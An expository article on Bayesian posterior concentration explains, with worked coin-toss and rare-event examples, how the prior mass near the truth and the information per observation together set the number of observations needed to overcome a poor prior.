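# Bayesian posterior concentration and how many observations a poor prior costs

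## Priors, posteriors and concentration on the truth

Posterior concentration means that a Bayesian's beliefs gather around the truth as data accumulate. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that might explain some data, and conditions on the data to get the posterior, a new distribution over the same hypotheses. Each hypothesis is itself a probability distribution for the data, and the set of hypotheses the prior covers is called the model. Posterior concentration theory is a branch of mathematical statistics concerned with when, and how fast, the posterior concentrates around the distribution that produced the data.

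A poor prior puts most of its probability in the wrong place. In simple problems, enough data will overcome any reasonable prior, but the number of observations needed varies a good deal. In an exercise from Nuclear TALENT's *When do priors matter?*, a teaching page for physicists, students compare several priors on the same coin. If the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, about 200 tosses bring the different posteriors most of the way together. If it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, an informative prior takes much longer to overcome than the others.

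Priors are useful because people know things before the data come in. Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, retells an example from the statistician L. Savage. A woman claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, a music expert claims to tell a page of Haydn from a page of Mozart, and a drunken friend claims to predict coin flips. Each gets ten right out of ten. Someone who was only guessing would do that about once in a thousand attempts, and a test that ignores background knowledge treats the three cases alike. Most people's prior would lead them to believe the music expert and to suspect that the friend was lucky or the coin unfair. But if the friend really could predict coin flips, the same prior would be a poor one, and ten flips would be too few to correct it.

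### Bayes' theorem as a ratio

Take a coin of unknown bias and write θ for its probability of landing heads. A hypothesis is a value of θ, and the model contains every value from 0 to 1, with the tosses independent of one another. Suppose n tosses produce s heads. The likelihood of θ is the probability that this hypothesis assigns to the sequence that came up, which is $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Now let B be any set of biases, say those between 0.5 and 0.7, and write Π for the prior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of B as a ratio:

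$$\Pi(B \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\int_B \theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\Pi(\theta)}{\int_0^1 \theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\Pi(\theta)}$$

The numerator adds up the likelihood over the hypotheses in B, weighting each by its prior probability. The denominator does the same over the whole model. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, and it is the probability the person would have given this sequence before seeing any tosses.

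Thomas Bayes worked out a case of this in an essay published in 1763, after his death. In Kleijn's account, someone places a white ball at random on a billiard table, out of the statistician's sight, then places n red balls at random and reports only how many of them lie closer to the cushion than the white one. Each red ball is like a toss of a coin whose bias is the white ball's position. The white ball was equally likely to land anywhere, so the prior is uniform. If k red balls are closer to the cushion, the posterior is the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, which has a single hump that narrows as n grows.

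Under a uniform prior, biases between 0.5 and 0.7 hold 20 per cent of the probability before any tosses. As the posterior narrows, their share rises to about 52 per cent after 6 heads in 10 tosses and about 96 per cent after 60 in 100. After 600 in 1,000, less than a billionth of the probability lies outside that range.

Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, write the same ratio for an arbitrary model, not just coins. The likelihood becomes the product of a hypothesis's densities at the n observations, and the integrals run over probability distributions instead of numbers. Castillo (2024), in *St-Flour lecture notes*, divides the numerator and denominator by the likelihood of the true distribution. This leaves the ratio unchanged but turns each likelihood into a likelihood ratio, which compares a hypothesis with the truth on the data so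 far.

Let B be a region of false hypotheses, with its posterior probability written in that form. As data accumulate, their likelihood ratios against the truth shrink, and so does the numerator. But B loses its posterior probability only if the numerator becomes small compared with the denominator. A prior with little weight on good hypotheses makes the denominator small as well, so the numerator has to shrink further, which takes more data.

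### One true distribution

All of this assumes that there is a true distribution to converge to. Ghosal and colleagues suppose that one fixed distribution, $P_0$, generates the observations independently, and ask what the posterior does as $n$ grows. Ghosh (1998), in *Bayesian Density Estimation*, adds that the Bayesian does not know $P_0$. The Bayesian computes a posterior in the ordinary way, and only the mathematician studying that posterior knows $P_0$.

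Castillo calls this the frequentist analysis of posterior distributions and contrasts it with assuming that the truth was drawn from the prior. Under that assumption, he points out, everything depends on the choice of prior, and two statisticians whose priors are close may still get completely different answers. The assumption is also of little use here, because a truth drawn from the prior seldom lands where the prior has little probability, so poor priors would be rare.

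Some Bayesians object to the idea of a true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, distinguish "classical" Bayesians, who believe in a true but unknown parameter, from subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and hold that there are no objective probability models. Diaconis and Freedman argue that subjectivists should still care about consistency. A subjectivist can imagine data from a particular distribution, compute the resulting posterior, and ask whether it would be an acceptable opinion to hold. If it would not, the prior needs another look. This check doesn't require believing that the imagined distribution is real. Kleijn's reason for assuming a true distribution is that without one there is no limit point, and talk of convergence loses most of its meaning.

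### Measuring the distance from a hypothesis to the truth

"Close to the truth" needs a definition, and the theory uses two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the true distribution over another. For true probabilities $p_0(x)$ and rival probabilities $p(x)$ it is

$$K(P_0, P) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

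with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. Suppose the coin really lands heads with probability 0.6 and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. Each head favours the truth by log(0.6/0.5), which is 0.182. Each tail counts against it by 0.223, since a fair coin produces tails more often. Heads come up 60 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201 nats per toss. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

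That number is small, so a single toss provides very little evidence, but the log-likelihood ratios of independent tosses add. After 100 tosses the typical total is 2 nats, and the data favour the truth over the fair coin by about 7.5 to 1. After 1,000 tosses it is about 20 nats, or more than 500 million to 1.

KL divergence depends on which distribution is the true one, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is 0.0204 if the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is a 0.6 probability of heads, and 0.0201 if the two are swapped. It can also be infinite, as when the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the rival hypothesis is a two-headed coin, which the first tail rules out for good.

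Hellinger distance behaves more like a distance on a map. Ghosal and colleagues define it by taking the square roots of the two densities and measuring the ordinary Euclidean distance between them:

$$h(P_0,P) = \Big(\sum_x \big(\sqrt{p_0(x)}-\sqrt{p(x)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Some authors include a factor of one half in the definition of Hellinger distance. Without it, the 0.6 coin is at a distance of 0.10 from the fair coin and 0.67 from the two-headed one, and the largest possible distance between two distributions is √2. For distributions that nearly agree, KL divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance. For the 0.6 coin and the fair one, the KL divergence is 0.0201 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0101.

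The theory requires both measures. KL divergence determines how fast evidence builds up, so it is the natural way to decide which hypotheses are near enough to the truth to count in the marginal likelihood. Hellinger distance is a convenient way to describe where the posterior concentrates.

### Consistency and contraction rate

A posterior is consistent at $P_0$ if the posterior probability of every fixed neighbourhood of $P_0$ tends to one as n grows. For the coin, this means that any interval around the true bias, however narrow, eventually holds nearly all the posterior probability. Diaconis and Freedman show that this happens if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around the true bias. Statisticians also use the term when choosing between hypotheses. In *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026), where each observation is an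 entire curve, consistency means that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis converges to one.

Consistency is a weak guarantee for anyone with a finite amount of data, because its definition doesn't include a sample size. A prior that spreads one trillionth of its probability over the biases above 0.55, and puts the rest below, is consistent for the 0.6 coin, just as the uniform prior is.

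A contraction rate adds some speed. It describes how fast a neighbourhood of the truth can shrink with the sample size and still hold nearly all the posterior probability. In symbols, a sequence $\varepsilon_n$ that tends to zero is a contraction rate if, for a large enough constant M,

$$\Pi\big(P : d(P,P_0) \ge M\varepsilon_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_n\big) \to 0$$

in probability when the data come from $P_0$. Here d is a distance such as Hellinger's. For a coin with a uniform prior the rate is 1/√n: the standard deviation of the posterior is about 0.048 after 60 heads in 100 tosses and about 0.015 after 600 in 1,000. Halving the width takes four times the data.

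A rate alone does not show how many observations it takes to overcome a poor prior. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) gives the standard contrast that the asymptotic rate does not depend on the prior in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, but depends heavily on it in nonparametric models, where the unknown is something like a whole curve. So a sensible prior on the coin and a bad one can share the rate 1/√n, but they differ in how many tosses it takes before that rate describes the posterior's behavior. Castillo notes that many of the arguments also work at a fixed sample size, with explicit constants, though some of these are large.

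### Three ways a prior can be poor

The mildest fault in a prior is giving the truth too little probability. For example, someone nearly sure that a coin is fair might give biases near 0.6 a total probability of one in a thousand, when the true bias is in that range. Data will correct this prior, but doing so takes extra observations. How many depends mainly on how much probability the prior puts near the truth, and much less on where the prior peaks. Nuclear TALENT's exercise includes an "anti-prior" that makes a two-headed or two-tailed coin the most probable. Seeing both faces rules those coins out, but the prior still does well because it has enough probability in the middle to behave like a uniform prior from then on.

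A prior can also give the truth no probability. The person may accept that a coin could have any bias and yet hold a prior that gives no probability to biases above 0.5. No number of heads will then give those biases any posterior probability. As Castillo observes, a set with prior probability zero has posterior probability zero, because the numerator in Bayes' rule is an integral over that set with respect to the prior. In Kleijn's extreme case, the prior puts all its probability on a single hypothesis, so the posterior equals the prior whatever the data.

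Finally, the model may be misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the truth. Suppose a machine tosses coins in pairs, and the two coins in a pair always land the same way up, heads as often as tails. Someone who assumes independent tosses with a fixed bias has no hypothesis that describes this. Their posterior will concentrate on a bias of 0.5, and they will keep predicting one head and one tail in half of all pairs, although no pair ever lands that way.

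These last two faults are more alike than they look. Kleijn remarks that hypotheses with zero prior probability play no role for practical purposes, since dropping them from the model doesn't change the posterior. But the faults differ in how they can be fixed. Someone whose prior stops at 0.5 can spread it over the rest of the interval, while no reweighting of independent tosses will produce a pair of coins that always match.

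Diaconis and Freedman point out that a Bayesian can grow more and more certain of a wrong answer when an observation, unlike a coin flip, has infinitely many possible outcomes. This can happen even under a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, in a weak sense of "neighbourhood". That is one reason to measure prior mass near the truth as the prior probability of the distributions within a small KL divergence of the true one.

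If the prior puts mass near the truth, then as a rule of thumb the number of observations needed is roughly the logarithm of one over that mass, divided by the information per observation. That information is the KL divergence between the truth and the hypotheses that the data must rule out. The main theorem of Ghosal and colleagues contains a counterpart to this rule, requiring the prior mass near the truth to be at least exp(−Cnε²), where n is the sample size, ε is the convergence rate and C is a constant. The theorem also limits the size of the model, because some of the many false hypotheses in a large model may fit the data by luck.

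Suppose a person is nearly certain that the 0.6 coin is fair and puts a prior mass of only one in a thousand near the truth. Offsetting that prior takes 6.9 nats of evidence, or about 343 tosses at 0.0201 nats per toss. A prior mass of one in a million only doubles the number of tosses, to about 686. Weak evidence increases it far more. If the true bias is 0.51, each toss yields about 0.0002 nats against the fair coin, and the person who started at one in a thousand needs some 34,500 tosses.

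## Separate hypotheses and the data needed to overturn a small prior probability

The figure of 686 tosses for a one-in-a-million prior comes from the simplest case in the theory. The hypotheses form a finite or infinite list, and each has a positive prior probability. The true hypothesis is on the list and has prior probability w. The amount of data needed to overturn a small w grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

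### The log-odds rule

To compare the truth with one rival, divide one posterior probability by the other. The marginal likelihood cancels, which leaves the ratio form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{\Pi(P_0 \mid \text{data})}{\Pi(P \mid \text{data})} = \frac{p_0(X_1)}{p(X_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{p_0(X_n)}{p(X_n)} \times \frac{\Pi(P_0)}{\Pi(P)}$$

The data affect the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratios. James Hawthorne's article *Inductive Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a warped coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. Someone first considers it 100 times more plausible that the coin is fair than that it has a 3/4 probability of heads. The results are about 18,000 times more probable under the 3/4 hypothesis, so the person ends up favouring it by about 178 to 1.

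Logarithms turn the product into a sum. In nats, the three-quarters hypothesis starts 4.6 behind, the tosses add 9.8, and it finishes 5.2 ahead. In general each observation raises the log odds by the KL divergence $K(P_0,P)$ on average. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining prior probability, the truth starts about ln(1/w) behind, where ln is the natural logarithm. On average it draws level after

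$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/w)}{K(P_0,P)}$$

observations. For the 0.6 coin and a prior of one in a million, the deficit is 13.8 nats, hence the 686 tosses. Odds of 99 to 1 take another 4.6 nats, or 914 tosses in all.

For much of this time the posterior barely seems to move. After 343 tosses, half the number typically needed to reach even odds, someone who started at one in a million will typically give the 0.6 hypothesis a probability of only one in a thousand. Most of the visible change comes between about toss 458 and toss 914, when the typical posterior rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

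The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that, with several rivals, the odds against the true hypothesis are the sum of each rival's odds against it, so they are small only when every rival's odds are small. Suppose the list also contains a bias of 0.59, with the same one-in-a-million prior as 0.6. The fair coin is ruled out about as fast as before, but each toss yields only 0.0002 nats against 0.59, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 for 0.6 over 0.59 takes about 22,000 tosses. The delay matters little for predicting the coin, because the two biases give nearly the same predictions.

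If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the KL divergence between them is zero. Hawthorne points out in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that no amount of data will then change their prior odds. The odds also compare only the hypotheses being considered, and an alternative that nobody has thought of might fit the data better than any of them.

### Luck and a finite-sample guarantee

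The log-odds rule describes an average. For the 0.6 coin, the gain from a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.199 nats, ten times the average gain. Over n tosses, the average total gain grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √n, so the log-odds eventually favor the true hypothesis. But after 686 tosses that standard deviation is still about 5.2 nats.

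Ordinary variation in the number of heads can change the posterior probability greatly. If the 0.6 hypothesis is true, the expected number of heads in 686 tosses is about 412, which turns a one-in-a-million prior into roughly even odds. The posterior probability of that hypothesis is about 0.6 per cent after 399 heads and 99.6 per cent after 425, although both counts are only about one standard deviation from the mean. A 95 per cent chance of reaching at least even odds requires about 1,260 tosses by the normal approximation, nearly twice as many.

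Hawthorne's likelihood ratio convergence theorem, first published in 1993, gives a guarantee without the approximation. One part covers observations that could refute the rival outright. If each of m independent observations has a probability of at least δ of producing an outcome that is impossible under the rival, then the chance of at least one such outcome is at least

$$1-(1-\delta)^m$$

Nineteen independent observations, each with a 10 per cent chance of an outcome the rival hypothesis rules out, give an 86.5 per cent chance of at least one such outcome. A single one takes the rival's posterior to zero, however large its prior was. Hawthorne's example compares a theory on which protons decay very rarely with one on which they never do. If the first theory is true, a detector that watches enough protons for long enough will almost surely record a decay, which would refute the second.

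The other part covers rivals that no single outcome can refute, like the fair coin. Here the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Let V be the variance of the log-likelihood ratio per observation, and L the number of nats needed. After n independent observations the total has mean nK and variance nV. To miss the target, it must fall short of its mean by at least nK − L, so once nK exceeds L,

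$$\Pr(\text{total} \le L) \le \frac{nV}{(nK-L)^2}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of the Non-Falsifying Refutation Theorem* works through this argument. With L at 13.8 nats and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 3,170 tosses of the 0.6 coin. The version of the theorem in the main article requires about 199,000, because it replaces the coin's actual variance V, which is 0.04, with a cruder bound of at least 4.

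Both figures are far above the 1,260 tosses that suffice. Hawthorne describes the cruder bound as a worst case and expects the true probability of success to be much higher for nearly any pair of hypotheses. The theorem is more useful for its generality than for planning an experiment. It contains no prior probabilities, so people who disagree about the prior can all accept it, and the observations can come from different kinds of experiments.

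### The total cost in prediction

A small prior on the truth also leads to worse forecasts. Suppose a person gives probabilities for each observation before it arrives and scores each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A Bayesian forecasts with a mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their current posterior probabilities. Someone who knew the truth would forecast with $P_0$. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves that the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that person's by at most ln(1/w), however long the forecasting goes on. The paper credits the result to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978.

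The proof is short. Let x be the whole sequence of observations so far, and m(x) its marginal likelihood. This is a sum over the list, and one of its terms is $w\,p_0(x)$. The other terms are never negative, so

$$m(x) \ge w\,p_0(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{p_0(x)}{m(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the excess loss, which is the Bayesian's total log loss over the sequence, −ln m(x), minus the total for someone who knows the truth, −ln p₀(x). The bound holds for every sequence, so it also holds on average. The expected excess on any one observation is the KL divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) writes the sum of these divergences as a single divergence between two distributions over whole sequences. The observations need not be independent, so each may depend on all the earlier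 ones.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of the truth is $w\,p_0(x)/m(x)$, so the excess loss so far is the logarithm of the truth's posterior divided by its prior. This reaches ln(1/w) if the forecaster eventually becomes certain of the truth. Someone whose belief in the 0.6 coin has risen from one in a million to one half has lost 13.1 nats and can lose only 0.7 more. For most of the first 686 tosses, this person's forecast is close to 50 per cent and loses about 0.02 nats per toss.

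The total limits how many forecasts can be badly wrong, but it doesn't determine when the losses come. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that if the total expected squared error is c, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than ε is at most c/ε². *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* applies the same kind of cumulative bound to several measures of error, and for coin tosses it implies that c is at most half of ln(1/w). With a prior of one in a million, c is at most 6.9, so the expected number of forecasts off by more than five percentage points is at most about 2,760. In the two-hypothesis coin example, the actual number is a little over 700. The bound is looser because it has to hold for any list on which the truth has that prior.

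These are averages over the data, and a single run can do worse. The realised excess loss can't exceed ln(1/w) on any sequence, but the sum of the KL divergences can, because each divergence averages over outcomes that could have occurred but didn't. Lattimore and colleagues show that with 95 per cent probability the sum stays below a limit that works out at about 228 nats for a one-in-a-million prior. The corresponding limit for squared Hellinger distance is about 20. They also show that the KL limit can't be improved much, using the example of a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. If the fair coin starts with a long run of heads, the mixture gives tails almost no probability on the next toss, and the expected loss on that toss is large.

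Unlucky data can lower the posterior probability of the true hypothesis before later data raise it. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that Lattimore and colleagues use in their proofs, implies that the probability of this posterior ever falling to a fraction δ of the prior is at most δ. If the prior is one in a million, the posterior therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to one in ten million.

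### Solomonoff's universal prior

The loss bound holds for any list of hypotheses that includes the true one, so a very long list is attractive. Solomonoff's universal prior covers every distribution over sequences that a computer program can calculate. It gives each one a weight w of about $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then ln(1/w) is about ℓ ln 2, and a hypothesis has a small prior probability when its shortest program is long. A prior of one in a million corresponds to a program of about 20 bits.

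*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that if any computable distribution generates the data, the total expected squared error of the universal prior's forecasts is less than ℓ ln 2 plus a constant. When the sequence is deterministic, the probabilities that the forecasts give to wrong symbols add up to at most ℓ ln 2 over the infinite sequence. An endless row of ones has a very short program, so the predicted probability of another one quickly approaches 1.

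When the true coin has bias 0.6 and the alternative is a fair coin, each extra bit in the program for the true hypothesis requires about 34 more tosses. Even a true hypothesis that needs 1,000 bits, which puts its prior near $10^{-301}$, would match the fair coin's posterior probability after about 34,400 tosses. It takes about as many tosses to overcome a one-in-a-thousand prior when the true bias is 0.51. The bound is hard to use in practice because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, and that length depends to some extent on the programming language.

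A poor prior adds little error partly because the forecaster averages over hypotheses. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* considers a minimum description length (MDL) forecaster, which uses only one hypothesis at a time, the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For coin tosses, the paper's bound on this forecaster's total squared error is of order $2^\ell$, compared with order $\ell$ for the mixture. When $\ell$ is 20 bits, these are about a million and 20, ignoring constant factors.

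### Weak evidence and rare events

Weak evidence tends to cost more than a small prior, because only the prior appears inside a logarithm in the log-odds rule. This table gives the average number of observations needed to reach even odds:

| Truth and rival | Nats per observation | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 0.6 against 0.5 | 0.0201 | 343 | 686 | 1,029 |
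| Coin, 0.55 against 0.5 | 0.0050 | 1,379 | 2,758 | 4,138 |
| Event rate, 2 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000 | 0.00039 | 17,900 | 35,700 | 53,600 |

Halving the gap between the two coins quadruples the number of tosses needed. For the 0.6 coin, the prior would have to fall from one in a million to one in $10^{24}$ to have the same effect.

Low event rates take many observations to tell apart because most observations provide almost no information. When the true rate is 2 in 1,000 and the rival is 1 in 1,000, an occurrence adds 0.69 nats in favour of the true rate and a non-occurrence subtracts 0.001. Overturning a prior probability of one in a million then takes about 35,700 observations, of which only about 71 are occurrences. If both rates are ten times higher, it takes about 3,530 observations, again with about 71 occurrences. If the rates are 2 and 1 in a million, it takes about 36 million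 observations, with about 72 occurrences. The number of occurrences is therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of observations.

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, prove a version of this for a rate p that could take any value. For a broad class of priors, the posterior mean after n observations will probably be close to p, say within 10 per cent of it, once the expected number of occurrences, np, exceeds a constant. That constant depends on the prior and the accuracy wanted, but not on p. An earlier theorem by Diaconis and Freedman guaranteed this only when np exceeded a threshold proportional to 1/p. For a rate a thousand times smaller, the newer result reduces the required increase in observations from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

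For a uniform prior, their proof shows that 2,000 expected occurrences are enough to be within 10 per cent of the true rate with 90 per cent probability. A normal approximation suggests that about 270 would be enough. No condition weaker than a minimum for np would work. If np is 1, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no occurrences, in which case the person cannot tell a rate of one in a million from a much lower one.

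The constant can be large if the prior is poor. The theorem allows a prior density that falls to zero with p, provided it falls like some power of p. With a density proportional to $p^{j-1}$, computing the posterior mean amounts to adding j imaginary occurrences to the data. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the constant must then exceed j/3, so j = 3,000 requires over 1,000 expected occurrences.

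If the density falls exponentially fast, the result fails, and no constant number of occurrences is enough for every rate. Their example is a density proportional to $e^{-1/p}$, for which the number of observations has to grow like 1/p². The log-odds rule explains why. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and compare it with 2 in 1,000. The prior density at the true rate is lower by a factor of $e^{500}$, a deficit of 500 nats. Each observation yields about 0.0003 nats, so making up the deficit takes about 1.6 million observations and 1,600 occurrences. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, the deficit is 5,000 nats and each observation yields a tenth as much information, so making it up takes about 163 million observations and 16,000 occurrences.

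Fudenberg and colleagues apply the theorem to a physician who must choose between a routine surgery and a new drug, each with a small chance of a life-threatening complication. She chooses the drug only if she estimates that its complication rate is lower than the surgery's by some margin. If her priors for both treatments fall no faster than a power of p, and she has enough data on each, she will very probably choose the surgery whenever it is safer. The exception is when the drug's complication rate is so low that the expected number of complications falls below the constant. The guarantee fails if her prior for the surgery has the exponential form, even if her prior for the drug still falls no faster than a power of p. She may then need far more data to learn how rare the surgery's complications are, and until she has it, she may choose the drug even though it is more dangerous.

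## Prior mass near the truth and the sample size it requires

Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, every value has prior probability zero, including the true one. The log-odds rule would then require infinitely many tosses, yet someone with a uniform prior learns the bias without trouble. The rule fails because it counts only the prior probability of the exact truth. If the true bias is 0.6, a bias of 0.601 predicts the tosses nearly as well, and its log-likelihood takes about 480,000 tosses, on average, to fall one nat behind. For a continuous parameter, the combined prior probability of values this close to the truth replaces w.

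### Which hypotheses are near enough

Ghosal and colleagues define the neighbourhood by two conditions on the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation:

$$B(\varepsilon)=\Big\{P:\; E_0\Big[\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p(X)}\Big]\le\varepsilon^2 \;\text{ and }\; E_0\Big[\Big(\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p(X)}\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

Here $E_0$ is the average over observations from the true distribution. The first quantity is the KL divergence, and the second is the mean square of the same log ratio. The bound is ε² because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so ε itself works as a radius.

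The first condition limits how much evidence a hypothesis loses to the truth on average, and the second limits how much chance can add to that loss. Suppose an event happens once in a million observations, and another hypothesis makes it $e^{1000}$ times rarer. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats because the event is so rare, but the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio is about 1. Over 10,000 observations the average loss is 10 nats, but the loss is almost zero in about 99 runs out of 100 and about 1,000 nats in the other.

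*Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) draws the same distinction. A condition on the mean alone bounds the expected value of the denominator in Bayes' theorem, but a bound that holds with high probability also needs a condition on the variance. The variance condition changes little for ordinary coins. If the coin is fair and the rival's bias differs from 1/2 by a small δ, the KL divergence is about 2δ² and the mean square is about 4δ².

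A small Hellinger distance would not be enough. A hypothesis that gives probability zero to a 1-in-10,000 event is at Hellinger distance 0.01 from the truth, a tenth of the distance between the 0.6 coin and the fair one. Yet its KL divergence is infinite, and 10,000 observations have a 63 per cent chance of including the event and so refuting the hypothesis. Ghosal and colleagues show that if no outcome is more than M times as probable under the truth as under the hypothesis, the KL divergence is at most 2h²(1 + ln M), where h is the Hellinger distance.

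### A lower bound on the marginal likelihood

Let D be the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood of the true distribution:

$$D=\int \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\,d\Pi(P)$$

This is the denominator in the likelihood-ratio form of Bayes' theorem, so the theory needs a lower bound on it. The proof by Ghosal and colleagues has three steps.

The first step discards every hypothesis outside B(ε). The integrand is never negative, so this can only reduce D. Write $\Pi_B$ for the prior restricted to the neighbourhood and rescaled to total one. Then

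$$D\;\ge\;\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\int\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\,d\Pi_B(P)$$

Next comes Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It turns the remaining integral into a sum over observations:

$$\log\int\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\,d\Pi_B(P)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i,\qquad Y_i=\int\log\frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\,d\Pi_B(P)$$

The $Y_i$ are independent. Each has mean at least −ε², by the first condition on the neighbourhood, and variance at most ε², by the second condition and another use of Jensen's inequality.

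The last step is Chebyshev's inequality. The sum has a mean of at least −nε² and a variance of at most nε². To end up below −(1 + C)nε², for some positive C, it must fall short of its mean by at least Cnε². The probability of that is at most nε²/(Cnε²)², which simplifies to 1/(C²nε²). So with probability at least 1 − 1/(C²nε²),

$$D\;\ge\;\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\;e^{-(1+C)n\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 1, the bound holds with 95 per cent probability once nε² reaches 20.

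Shen and Wasserman (2001), in *Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, independently found nearly the same bound without using Jensen's inequality. They apply Chebyshev's inequality to each nearby hypothesis separately. The data may give some of these hypotheses an unusually low likelihood, but with high probability this leaves at least half the prior mass in the neighbourhood unaffected. Their bound is therefore half the prior mass times exp(−2nε²).

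The bound holds for any radius, but a badly chosen radius makes it very weak. For 2,000 tosses of a fair coin, exactly half of them heads, and a uniform prior, D is about 0.028. A neighbourhood of biases within 0.05 of the truth has prior mass 0.1, but ε² has to be about 0.01, and with C = 1 the bound is 0.1 × $e^{-40}$. A smaller neighbourhood has less prior mass, but the likelihood falls less within it. For these tosses, the biases within 0.011 of the truth have prior mass 0.022, and their log-likelihood is at most half a nat below that of the truth. They alone contribute at least 0.0136 to D, about half of its value.

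### The working rule

Now consider a region of hypotheses several times farther from the truth than ε. If the data reliably rule them out, their likelihood ratios fall off exponentially in nε², at a rate that increases with their distance. (The next section uses tests to show when this holds for all of them at once.) The posterior probability of the region is its averaged likelihood ratio divided by D. It goes to zero if D is not too small, which requires

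$$\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant C. Taking logarithms and ignoring the constant gives the working rule:

$$n\varepsilon^2\approx\ln\frac{1}{\Pi(B(\varepsilon))},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\approx\frac{\ln\big(1/\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This has the same form as the log-odds rule, with the mass of a neighbourhood in place of w and ε² in place of the KL divergence from a rival. But here the person chooses ε, the accuracy they want, and a smaller ε both raises the numerator and reduces the denominator.

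Suppose the coin is fair and we want to learn its bias to within 0.05. The KL divergence at that distance is 0.005, which we can use as ε² because the rule already ignores constants. A uniform prior puts mass 0.1 on the neighbourhood, so the deficit is 2.3 nats and n is about 2.3/0.005 = 460. If half of 460 tosses are heads, the posterior probability that the bias is within 0.05 of the truth is about 97 per cent.

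### How fast the mass shrinks with the radius

In a regular model with d parameters, each distribution corresponds to a single parameter value, and near the truth the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in every direction. The neighbourhood is then roughly an ellipsoid with a width proportional to ε, and its prior mass is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$ times the prior density at the truth. The deficit is therefore d ln(1/ε) plus a constant. If the prior density around the truth is a thousand times lower, the constant is 6.9 nats higher for every ε.

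The number of parameters matters more. Suppose ten coins are fair, but their biases are treated as unknown and given independent uniform priors, and one toss of all ten counts as a single observation. A total KL divergence of 0.005 then corresponds to a ball of radius 0.05 in ten dimensions, whose prior mass is about $2.5\times10^{-13}$, a deficit of 29 nats. The rule gives about 5,800 observations, compared with 460 for a single coin.

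For regular models, the rule slightly overstates the number of observations needed. Solving it for ε gives a rate of √(ln n / n), but the true rate is 1/√n. Ghosal and colleagues note this problem in their own main theorem and fix it by comparing the prior mass of B(ε) with that of successive shells around it, instead of with the whole prior. A shell between j and 2j radii from the truth holds at most about $(2j)^d$ times as much mass as the ball, however small ε is, so the logarithm disappears. The distant hypotheses that hold most of the prior mass hardly matter because the data rule them out early. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* also obtains 1/√n for a regular model when the prior density is bounded away from zero and infinity.

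In some models, many parameter values give the same distribution. Suppose a magnet under the table can bias a coin, and the probability of heads is 1/2 + ab, where a is the strength of the magnet and b is how magnetic the coin is. If either is zero, the coin is fair whatever the other is, so the parameter values that describe a fair coin form a cross, and the model is singular there. If the true coin is fair, the KL divergence is zero everywhere on the cross, so more parameter values lie within a given divergence of the truth than if only one point described a fair coin.

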